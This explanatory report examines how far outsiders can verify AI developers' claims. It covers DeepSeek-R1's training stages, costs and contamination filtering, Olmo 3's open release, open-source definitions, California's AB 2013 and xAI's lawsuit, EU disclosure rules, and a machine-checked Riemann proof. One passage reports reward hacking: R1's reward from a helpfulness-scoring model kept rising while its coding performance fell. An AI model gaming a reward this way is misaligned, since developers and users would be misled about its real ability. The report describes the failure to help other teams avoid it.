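If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the answers with positive values more likely. If all 16 are wrong, training has no correct answer to reinforce. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the paper for Nature, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that the method therefore needs a base model that already guesses fairly well. A model with a 1% chance of solving a question will get all 16 answers wrong 85% of the time, compared with 19% for a model with a 10% chance.

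The pre-training data therefore matters a great deal to the claim. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of written reasoning. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This is strong evidence that the method works on this base model, but it does not show that the model learned to reason from scratch. As with the Qwen experiments, outsiders would need the pre-training data to tell how much of the reasoning came from pre-training.

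R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English, so DeepSeek built R1 in several further stages. The paper gives scores for each stage.

| Version | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Thousands of readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
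| Dev3 | About 800,000 examples, some unrelated to reasoning | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | More reinforcement learning, including general questions | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The table shows that R1-Zero was already nearly as good at competition mathematics as the final model, which scored 79.8%, and that the later stages mainly made the model better at conversation. Readers could have learned little about the method from the final score alone. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on the three intermediate versions, though, because DeepSeek doesn't appear to have released them.

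### What changed in peer review

R1 is thought to be the first major language model to go through peer review. Nature has offered to publish referees' reports and authors' replies since 2020, and Nature (2025) announced that it would do so automatically for papers submitted from June 16 of that year. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the R1 team responded to the referees by describing the model in less human terms and adding details about safety and the types of training data. The supplementary material gave the training cost for the first time.

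The tone of *DeepSeek-R1* changed only partly between versions. The January abstract said that R1-Zero developed "numerous powerful and intriguing reasoning behaviors". The revised abstract describes particular patterns, such as checking an answer, but the paper still celebrates an "aha moment" in which the model interrupts its own working. The paper also explains that DeepSeek designed part of R1's conversational style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek rewrote R1's training examples in a first-person voice that users find more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. A reader who saw only R1's answers could easily have taken the style as evidence of human-like thought.

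| Subject | What the revised paper gives | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English | The documents and a list of sources |
| Later training data | The number and type of questions, with a few examples | The questions and answers themselves |
| Training procedure | Stages, reward rules, learning rates and number of steps | The full training code |
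| Train-test overlap | The filtering method and its known weakness | The remaining overlap for each benchmark |

The DeepSeek-R1 paper gives detailed figures, but they leave the size of R1-Zero's training set unclear. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats. The paper reports this as 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies a set of about 208,000 questions. But the four types of reasoning question in the paper's data table add up to only about 80,000. DeepSeek may have used a larger set for R1-Zero than the table lists, or one of the figures may be wrong, which anyone with the data could check by counting the questions.

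The section on overlap is more useful. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a run of ten words or tokens with a test question or its solution, including about six million documents in mathematics alone. Guo and colleagues admit that this filter misses paraphrases, so R1 may have seen versions of benchmarks released before 2024. They also say that the base model's data ends in July 2024, so results on later problems are more trustworthy because the base model is unlikely to have memorized them. On coding problems published between August 2024 and January 2025, R1 scored 65.9% and DeepSeek's earlier chat model, V3, scored 36.2%. The later training data could still have included some of these problems, since Guo and colleagues say that the mathematics questions came from competitions before 2023 but give no clear date limit for the coding problems.

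The paper rates the safety of R1 itself as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as better when R1 is combined with DeepSeek's separate risk-control system. Outsiders can test the first rating because they can download the weights. The second is less relevant to them, since anyone running R1 on their own computers may not have that system. The paper also acknowledges that further training could remove the model's safeguards.

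*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post about a critical review of the research, objects to the limited safety evaluations and the possible contamination of the training data. It also questions the peer review and calls for mandatory data documentation and independent audits. Referees can ask a company to explain its data, but unless they see the data, they can only judge whether the explanation is plausible.

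### What the $294,000 covers

Many headlines gave the cost of training R1 as $294,000. DeepSeek used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing the training examples took another 5,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek multiplied the total, 147,000 chip-hours, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get the $294,000.

The $294,000 figure leaves out the base model, which cost about $6 million more according to Scientific American. On those figures, the R1 stages made up less than 5% of the combined cost. The $6 million is also incomplete because it excludes earlier research and trial experiments, as an investor quoted by Fortune (2025) pointed out. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports outside estimates for the base model ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. DeepSeek's cost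 table also omits experiments it ran on a smaller model, using a different type of chip, before training R1.

Repeating the last part of the work would therefore cost roughly $294,000 for someone who already had the base model, the questions and the right settings. That figure is of very little use for estimating what a competitor would spend to develop a similar model from scratch.

### Whether R1 learned from OpenAI's models

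Soon after R1 came out, the media reported that researchers at OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of training it on answers from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples those models generated. The paper says that DeepSeek's own models produced the examples R1 learned from, and that people checked many of them. It acknowledges that some web pages in the base model's data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model could have learned from them indirectly. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such material in the final phase of pre-training.

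Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that the rebuttal was "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples. These attempts show that DeepSeek probably didn't need the examples, but they are weaker evidence that it didn't use them, because it might still have taken a shortcut.

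Publishing the 800,000 examples would have let outsiders look for phrases typical of OpenAI's models, but the results would not have been conclusive, because a company could rewrite those passages before publishing. Records of which model produced each example would be better evidence, and DeepSeek could show them to an inspector in confidence. OpenAI may also have useful records if particular accounts requested unusually large numbers of answers.

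*The Law of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and US officials have publicly accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of training on American models' outputs. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* dates OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations to February 2026 and the White House's to April. These accusations make the question about R1 more reasonable to ask, but they don't answer it.

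### Rebuilding R1 without its data

Other researchers quickly used DeepSeek's description. Sun said that almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. The paper also reports failures, which can help other teams avoid paying to repeat them. When DeepSeek rewarded R1 using another model's scores for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while R1's performance on coding problems fell. DeepSeek therefore used such rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps.

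Hugging Face started a project to rebuild the whole process in public. Its *Open R1* describes the aim as building "the missing pieces of the R1 pipeline", and includes scripts for training models and generating training data. The team had to make its own data because DeepSeek had released none. On a copy of the launch post, Hugging Face's *Open-R1*, one reader objected that the project couldn't be called a reproduction without test results, and another replied that there was nothing to test yet.

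Without the original data, even a finished project would be a replication, not a reproduction. Suppose a team follows the paper's settings with its own 80,000 questions and gets 70% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero. Its questions may have been too easy or too hard, its code may differ from DeepSeek's, or the paper may have left out an important step. The team would have to investigate each possibility with expensive training runs. A score of 78% would be much more informative, because it would show that the method doesn't depend on DeepSeek's questions.

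A team could also fill the gap by collecting answers from R1 and training a smaller model to imitate them, as DeepSeek did with six Qwen and Llama models. But training on R1's answers can't show that reinforcement learning alone would have produced the same ability. The choice of starting model can also make benchmark scores misleading. One of DeepSeek's six was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had memorized much of MATH-500, one of the benchmarks DeepSeek used to test the trained models.

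### What the Olmo 3 release contains

In *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models* (May 2025), Tunstall was still asking whether anyone could train a fully open reasoning model. Olmo 3 includes several, with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues call the release a "model flow", meaning every stage, intermediate version and piece of data that went into the models.

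| Part of the release | A question it can help answer |
|---|---|
| Data for the three rounds of base training | Did the base model see this test question, fact or type of solution? |
| Data for the later training | Did the developers train the model on this kind of task, and with what answers? |
| Code for filtering and removing duplicates | What did the developers leave out, and would a different filter change the model? |
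| Training code | Does the method work as described, and what happens without one step? |
| Intermediate versions | When did the model acquire an ability? |
| Training logs | Did the run go smoothly, or did something unusual happen that the paper doesn't mention? |
| Test software, with a tool for finding overlap | Can an outsider get the same scores, and how clean are the benchmarks? |

The release also includes separate RL-Zero models for mathematics, code, following instructions and general tasks. Researchers can use these to study the question that R1 left open. They can search the base model's training data for worked solutions and compare how well the model reasons before and after reinforcement learning. If the final model's style of solution was already common in the data, reinforcement learning may mostly have strengthened a pattern the base model had already learned.

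### Checking a benchmark step by step

Suppose a researcher tests Olmo 3 on the 500 chemistry questions from the Heron example, and it answers 312 correctly (62.4%). With the full release, the researcher can estimate how much overlap between the questions and the training data contributed to the score.

The researcher first searches all the training data for ten-word sequences from the questions, then reads the matches and discards stock phrases, like the LSAT opening that Zhang and colleagues found. This second step requires access to the text.

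Suppose 40 of the 500 questions have real matches, all in documents the developers added in the second round of base training, and that Olmo 3 gets 36 of these right (90%) and 276 of the other 460 (60%). The 30-point gap looks like memorization, but the matched questions may also be easier, since easy questions are more likely to appear on many websites.

An intermediate version can help separate the two. The researcher tests the version from just before the second round, and it gets 25 of the 40 matched questions right (62.5%) and 253 of the others (55%), so the matched questions were somewhat easier. After the second round, the score is 27.5 points higher on the matched questions but only 5 points higher on the others. If the matched questions would also have improved by 5 points without the overlap, the overlap added 22.5 points on 40 questions, or nine correct answers. Without those nine,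 Olmo 3's score would be 60.6%.

This is still an estimate. Forty questions are a small sample, and the second round may also have contained good chemistry lessons that happened to help most with those 40 topics. The researcher could test this by removing the matching documents and retraining from the intermediate version, which takes much less compute than starting again.

Nobody outside DeepSeek could do this for R1, because the company has not released the training data.

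The same kind of search can start from something the model wrote. If Olmo 3 gives a wrong boiling point for a chemical, a researcher can search the training data for the pages that share the longest exact phrases with the answer. A page with the same unusual wording and the same mistake is probably the source. But if thousands of pages contain a phrase, or none does, the researcher learns much less, because a model can combine information from many documents.

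### Why full release has limits

Few groups can afford to repeat the whole training process. The first round of Olmo 3's base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ calculations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. If a chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the model would need nearly 800,000 chip-hours, or about $1.6 million. The 7-billion-parameter version would cost about $340,000. These figures cover only one successful run of the first round. Most outside researchers will therefore search the data, test the intermediate versions or repeat a single stage.

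Even a group with enough money to repeat the training might not get an identical model. Computers round the result of each calculation, so when thousands of chips add the same numbers in a different order, the totals can differ slightly, and these differences can grow over a long training run. A fair check would be whether the new model's scores fall within the range that several runs of the same procedure produce, but few developers can afford several runs.

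Findings on Olmo 3 may also not apply to the strongest closed models. Ettinger and colleagues described Olmo 3.1 Think, with 32 billion parameters, as the strongest fully open reasoning model when they released it in December 2025. Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 800 times the figure for Olmo 3's first round of training. A larger model may memorize text after seeing it fewer times, or respond differently to the same reward. Compute is only a rough guide to ability, but a gap this large is a good reason to treat results from fully open models as hypotheses about the leading ones. Those results are better evidence about whether a measurement method works, because researchers can check the method's results against the actual training data.

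The law can stop developers from releasing data even if they want to. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* lists privacy, copyright, database rights, patents and secrets among the obstacles to distributing a large dataset internationally. A developer that publishes all its data may have to leave out material that a competitor uses in private, and its model might be weaker partly for that reason.

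### What "open source AI" has to include

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence, and people often call it open source. That label is accurate only if R1 meets the definition that the Open Source Initiative published on October 28, 2024. As Wolters Kluwer's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* summarises it, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and the developer must provide the weights and the complete source code for training and running it. The developer need not provide the training data, but must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system".

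R1 seems to fail this test. In the Initiative's forum discussion *DeepSeek-R1: does it conform to OSAID?*, a contributor pointed out that DeepSeek had released neither adequate information about the data nor the code for processing it and training the model. The revised paper describes the later training data better, but it does not supply that code or identify the sources of the pre-training data. Meta's Llama models also fall short, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, because Meta withholds information about its data sources. Olmo 3 provides much more than the definition requires.

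The main objection is that the definition is too lenient. FOSS Force (2025) lists critics' complaints, including the lack of an open data requirement and the fear that the label will dilute "open source" until the term is useless. Some doubt that the term can apply to AI at all. Amanda Brock and Bruce Perens, two prominent critics, were still unconvinced a year after the definition came out.

The Open Source Initiative replies in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on data that anyone may share. It argues that developers of open models should be able to learn from the same material as their closed competitors. It adds that its long-standing definition of open-source software doesn't require full reproducibility either, though it makes reproducibility possible. Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla, quoted in The New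 Stack's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024), argued that the rule already requires more than many supposedly open models provide. Carlo Piana, a board member of the Initiative, said the rule left room for later changes.

Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) supports the definition mainly because it makes clear which systems are not open source. But it argues that the standard should also reflect the views of people other than open-source developers.

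The Initiative has a good argument about who should be allowed to use the label, since a hospital may be able to describe its patient records but not publish them. But the critics are right that a description is a poor substitute for the data when someone is trying to check a claim. A skilled person might use the description to build a similar model with similar scores, but that model would have been trained on different documents, so it couldn't show whether the original was trained on a particular test question. A precise list of public sources, together with the filtering code, would be a better substitute, as long as the pages stayed online and unchanged.

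## California's training data law, xAI's lawsuit and the European rules

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a description of their training data, but not the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's definition has a similar requirement. The descriptions that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have posted are too general for anyone to check whether a benchmark question was in the training data or to rebuild a model. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is still trying to stop California from enforcing the law. The European Union requires a longer public summary, along with a technical file that only the authorities see.

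### The twelve topics

AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* reproduces the text of the law. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, free or paid, going back to releases from January 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website, and must do so again before each substantial update. The summary has to cover twelve topics, which come down to the following:

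- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range, and their types
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- whether and why the developer cleaned or changed the data
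- when the developer collected the data and when it first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning artificial data generated from other data

According to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025), the legislature wanted consumers to be able to compare AI systems and decide how far to trust them. Benchmarks were not the main concern, but the law defines training to include testing and validating a system, so a developer's test data arguably belongs in the summary too. However, the twelve topics the summary must cover do not include whether the test questions also appear in the rest of the data.

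The law exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft in national airspace, or by federal agencies for defence. It has no exemption for small developers or open-weight models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law sets no penalty of its own, and a state assembly committee expected California to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

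### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI posted

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in a few short paragraphs. Anthropic's summary is longer. Johnston quotes much of it in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* and thinks it is perhaps the best of the three but still breaks the law.

| Topic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
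|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public data, partners, users, and human trainers and researchers | Mainly the public internet and commercial suppliers |
| Amount | "Trillions of tokens" | "Billions of tokens" |
| Copyrighted material | May be included | May be included |
| Aggregate consumer information | May be included | May be included, if it is in the internet content or acquired datasets |
| Collection period | From about 2018 to the present | Varies by model; refers readers to the model cards |
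| First use | 2021 | No date |

Some of these answers are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Johnston points out that Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so "billions" is almost certainly far too low for Claude. He looked for the collection period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7 and did not find it. Anthropic also bought and scanned printed books on a large scale but does not mention this in its summary. OpenAI published GPT-3, with a list of data sources, a year before the date it gives for first using its datasets. OpenAI may mean only the datasets behind the systems that the law covers, but it doesn't explain this in the summary.

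xAI (2025) put its summary in its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, a document mainly about managing serious risks from its models. Popular AI reports that it names only broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. Much of this was already public. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* lists web crawling, licensed data and synthetic data as the company's sources.

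Suppose Heron's developer posted a summary like OpenAI's. A researcher who wanted to know whether the 500 chemistry questions were in the training data would learn only that the data included public material and came to trillions of tokens, which is true of most large models. The researcher would have no text to search and no list of websites. The dates would not help either, because a collection period that runs to the present doesn't show which questions are newer than a particular model. The summary would help even less with reproducing the training. The California summaries are therefore almost useless for checking a score or a claim about a training method.

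PYMNTS observed in *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic closely followed the law's phrase "high-level summary" and left out details of particular datasets. A more detailed summary could also have satisfied the law. One of the main questions in xAI's lawsuit is whether California can demand more than these companies disclosed.

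### The trade-secret claim

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal heard the request on February 23 and denied it on March 4. The company's arguments appear in xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

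The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has tried to keep secret. xAI says the sources and sizes of its datasets and its methods of cleaning them fit this definition. It gives the example of a company training a legal model. Every developer will think of using the courts' own websites, but one that also finds a less obvious collection of documents may build a better model. If it had to name that collection, its competitors would get it too.

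xAI argues that the law takes this property in two ways. Publishing a secret destroys the owner's right to keep others out, which xAI compares to the government seizing land. Even if a court rejects that comparison, xAI says, the law fails the test for regulations that go too far. Under that test, courts consider the economic harm, the nature of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the property. xAI began building its models in 2023, before any legislator had introduced the bill, and the law reaches back to 2022.

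Bernal found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on this claim. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticising the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry. xAI had described the kinds of secret a developer might have, but California says the company never identified one that the law would force it to publish. Identifying a secret in court is awkward for a company trying to protect it, but courts can keep such evidence confidential. xAI itself cited court orders that had done this for other companies' training data.

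*xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) explains why a summary may not reveal much. If xAI has a secret rule for choosing which documents to keep, it can say that it filters its data without disclosing the rule. Hattingh knew of no case in which anyone had won by comparing the disclosure of a trade secret to a seizure. He takes the other version of the claim more seriously, partly because a company can't now withdraw a model it released in 2022.

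xAI's claim seems weak if summaries like those already posted are enough to comply with the law. It would be much stronger if California required companies to name every supplier and website, which the words "sources or owners of the datasets" could allow. The law also gives companies no procedure for marking an answer as confidential.

### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI's free-speech claim starts from the principle that the First Amendment protects a decision not to speak, even about facts. The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to prove that it has a compelling interest and that the law is tightly fitted to it. Intermediate scrutiny requires a significant or substantial interest and a reasonably close fit. For factual, uncontroversial disclosures about a product, courts often use a looser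 test from a 1985 case, *Zauderer*. The disclosure then only has to be reasonably related to a substantial interest, without being unjustified or unduly burdensome.

xAI says strict scrutiny applies because the law dictates the subject of its speech and favours some viewpoints. As evidence of favouritism, it points to the exemptions for security, aviation and defence, and to a legislative analysis that gave the reduction of bias in AI as an aim. The argument about exemptions is not very persuasive, since a system for flying aircraft is a type of product and hardly a point of view.

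xAI's argument about usefulness is better. The company says consumers care about how well a model performs, and that test results from developers or outside certifiers tell them more than a list of datasets. Most people choosing a chatbot would probably agree. But a test result can depend on the training data, as it did when Qwen had memorized much of MATH-500. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a brief from researchers and two AI policy groups that lists "benchmark contamination" among the things undisclosed data can hide. Their argument supports disclosure in general better than it supports AB 2013, because the summaries posted so far don't reveal contamination.

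According to Popular AI, Bernal considered the summaries likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it would probably win. xAI disputes his reasoning. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI says the judge accepted that "consumer curiosity" was not a good enough reason for the law, but still denied the injunction by speculating that California might produce a better reason later.

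The vagueness claim rests on the constitutional rule that a law must give fair notice of what it requires. AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point", and xAI says it can't tell whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages, or whether it should cover only the data that trained a model or everything the developer considered. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a guide to the case from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, reports that Bernal found no likelihood of success on this claim either. The differences between the posted summaries suggest that xAI has a point about the wording. Still, a developer can comply in good faith with a law that leaves some room for judgement, and OpenAI and Anthropic both posted summaries.

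Bernal's ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, he decided only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief. He later paused the case in his court while xAI appealed, and developers still have to comply in the meantime.

### The appeal

xAI took the case to the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit in March. It called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. California replied in July that the summaries help people choose between products and are "classic commercial speech", a phrase quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

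Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in support of California, compares the summary to an ingredient label. xAI had argued that the summary can't be commercial speech because the company has no commercial motive to publish it. The brief answers that a food company has no motive to mention saturated fat, but the law can still require it to. The two sides also disagree about *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a 2024 case in which the same appeals court ruled against a California law that made social media platforms explain how they moderated categories such as hate speech. That law forced platforms to express opinions on contested political questions, whereas whether a dataset includes personal information is a question of fact, which a developer answers in its own words.

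The brief is less convincing about *Stolfi*, a 2025 case on drug prices in which the Ninth Circuit upheld a disclosure law. Under that law, companies reported to a state agency, which published the information unless it was a trade secret. Under AB 2013, companies disclose directly to the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology consider this difference irrelevant to whether the summaries are commercial speech, and they may be right. The difference matters more for the trade-secret claim, because an agency that can withhold secrets is the safeguard xAI says is missing. In its final brief, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect.

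The court heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The law is weak on this point because the summary must include the twelve topics but is "not limited to" them. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision. The decision will determine whether xAI gets temporary relief, but the underlying claims may still have to go back to Bernal.

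The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry a broad free-speech ruling would endanger other disclosure laws, including newer AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably do less damage, because legislators could add an exemption or clearer definitions.

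### The European summary

The EU's AI Act has required a public summary of training content for new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers fill in a template from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, so readers can compare their answers heading by heading. According to the Act's preamble, the summary should help people with legitimate interests, especially copyright holders, enforce their rights. It should be broad rather than technically detailed.

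Under one heading, developers are asked to list the most relevant domain names that their software crawled. The Commission instructs them to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content collected, with a lighter rule for small companies. In its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists types of site under this heading but no domain names. A list of domains would have been useful to researchers as well as publishers. If it included a site that hosts a benchmark, researchers would know to test for memorization, although the list would not prove that the benchmark's questions remained in the training data after filtering.

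xAI's answers are no more specific. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) answers the question about large public datasets by saying that the data came mainly from publicly available internet sources. The company has since taken the name SpaceXAI. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6* adds that its third-party data includes licensed images, material from creators and custom-made datasets. Since xAI publishes this much in Europe, it would struggle to argue that the same level of detail in California gives away its secrets. Its more plausible complaint is that California might demand more.

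The template makes some things clearer than the California summaries. OpenAI answers separately for several kinds of source and discloses that it may train on conversations from ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, depending on users' settings. A researcher with a private benchmark therefore has good reason to turn that setting off before entering the questions. OpenAI also dates its web crawling from about March 2013 to May 2026, whereas in its California summary it says it began collecting data in about 2018. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so the earlier date may refer to pages that others had archived.

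Maynard, who compared eleven European summaries, cautions that every figure is self-reported and unaudited. He also notes that models on the European market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a missing summary isn't necessarily a violation.

### What only the authorities see

The Act's technical documentation is much closer to what researchers want. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, a developer must record the model's architecture and number of parameters, how it trained the model, and why it made its main design choices. It must also record the source of the training data, how it selected and cleaned that data, the number of data points, and the computing power and time used for training. For the most capable models, which the Act treats as a possible systemic risk, the developer must also document its testing methods and results in detail. Developers of open-source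 models are exempt from this duty unless their model is in that group.

The developer gives the file on request to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities, which must protect trade secrets. Businesses that build on the model get a shorter version, and the public gets neither. Annex XI does not specifically mention train-test overlap, so even an official with the complete file might have to ask for that information.

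These duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that, since August 2, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the European market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The approaching deadline seems to have prompted some disclosure. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated July 29, about three months after the model's system card. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) followed a day later, although OpenAI had already used that model in its SWE-bench audit in February.

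### Who signed the code of practice

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for the technical documentation. Companies that don't sign the code must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

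OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral were among the companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025. Google signed with reservations, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned against requirements that would expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, calling the copyright provisions overreach and saying other parts would harm innovation.

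xAI's choice is consistent with its lawsuit, since it accepted rules about managing dangerous capabilities and resisted those about data. Signing the whole code did not make the other companies very open with the public, however. OpenAI signed it and still left out the domain names, and most of what the transparency chapter covers goes to authorities and business customers.

### What SB 53 adds

A separate California law for the largest developers, SB 53, also took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They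 must report serious safety incidents to the state.

The framework that contains xAI's training data summary is also its framework under SB 53. xAI (2026) issued a new edition in June.

SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish if they describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. Hattingh thinks this exemption, together with the obvious public interest in preventing disasters, makes such laws harder to challenge in court. The exemption also lets a company leave out details an outsider would need to repeat a safety test. SB 53 requires a summary of the company's assessment, but not the prompts, test questions or answers.

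### Written for other readers

| Rule | Main intended readers | What they would learn about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 | Consumers | Types of data source, rough size, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material |
| EU public summary | Copyright holders | The same in more detail, with large public datasets and the main websites, if the developer names them |
| EU technical documentation | Regulators | Architecture, training procedure, data provenance, computing power and test results, in confidence |
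| SB 53 | The public and state safety officials | How the company manages catastrophic risk, with a summary of its assessments |

Each rule gives its intended readers something they can use, at least when companies answer properly. An illustrator, for example, wants to know whether a company collected pictures from her website, and the number of tokens or the wording of a benchmark prompt doesn't help her. But the rules don't require any of the public documents to include the test settings or the overlap figure that a researcher checking Heron's 82% would want.

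Safety claims are also hard to check under AB 2013. CAIDP argues that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against a model helping with chemical or biological weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has removed it without knowing about the data. But on data cleaning, the law requires a developer to say only whether and why it cleaned its datasets, and a company can answer that it filtered them for quality and safety.

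Legislators could close part of the gap by requiring any developer that advertises a benchmark score to publish how much the benchmark overlaps with its training data and how it measured the overlap, or to state that it didn't measure it. This figure wouldn't reveal any supplier, website or filtering rule, so xAI's main trade-secret argument would hardly apply. It would also be a fact about a product the company is promoting, so the requirement should be easier to defend as a regulation of commercial speech. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's measurement unless someone independent could repeat it.

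## Checking without publication: machine-checked proofs and METR's review of Anthropic

Two results from November 2026 show how far outsiders can trust a claim when a company has not published how it built its model. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Within a day, others had confirmed by computer that it was correct. Two weeks earlier, METR, which had questioned AI companies about their models' internal reasoning, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication, so readers must take much of that estimate on trust.

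### How other people checked the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis, first proposed in 1859, is about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. For numbers s above 1, the function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …,

and mathematicians extend it to nearly all other complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

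Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. A small program called the kernel accepts a theorem only if each step follows from the axioms or from theorems it has already accepted. The proof builds on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.

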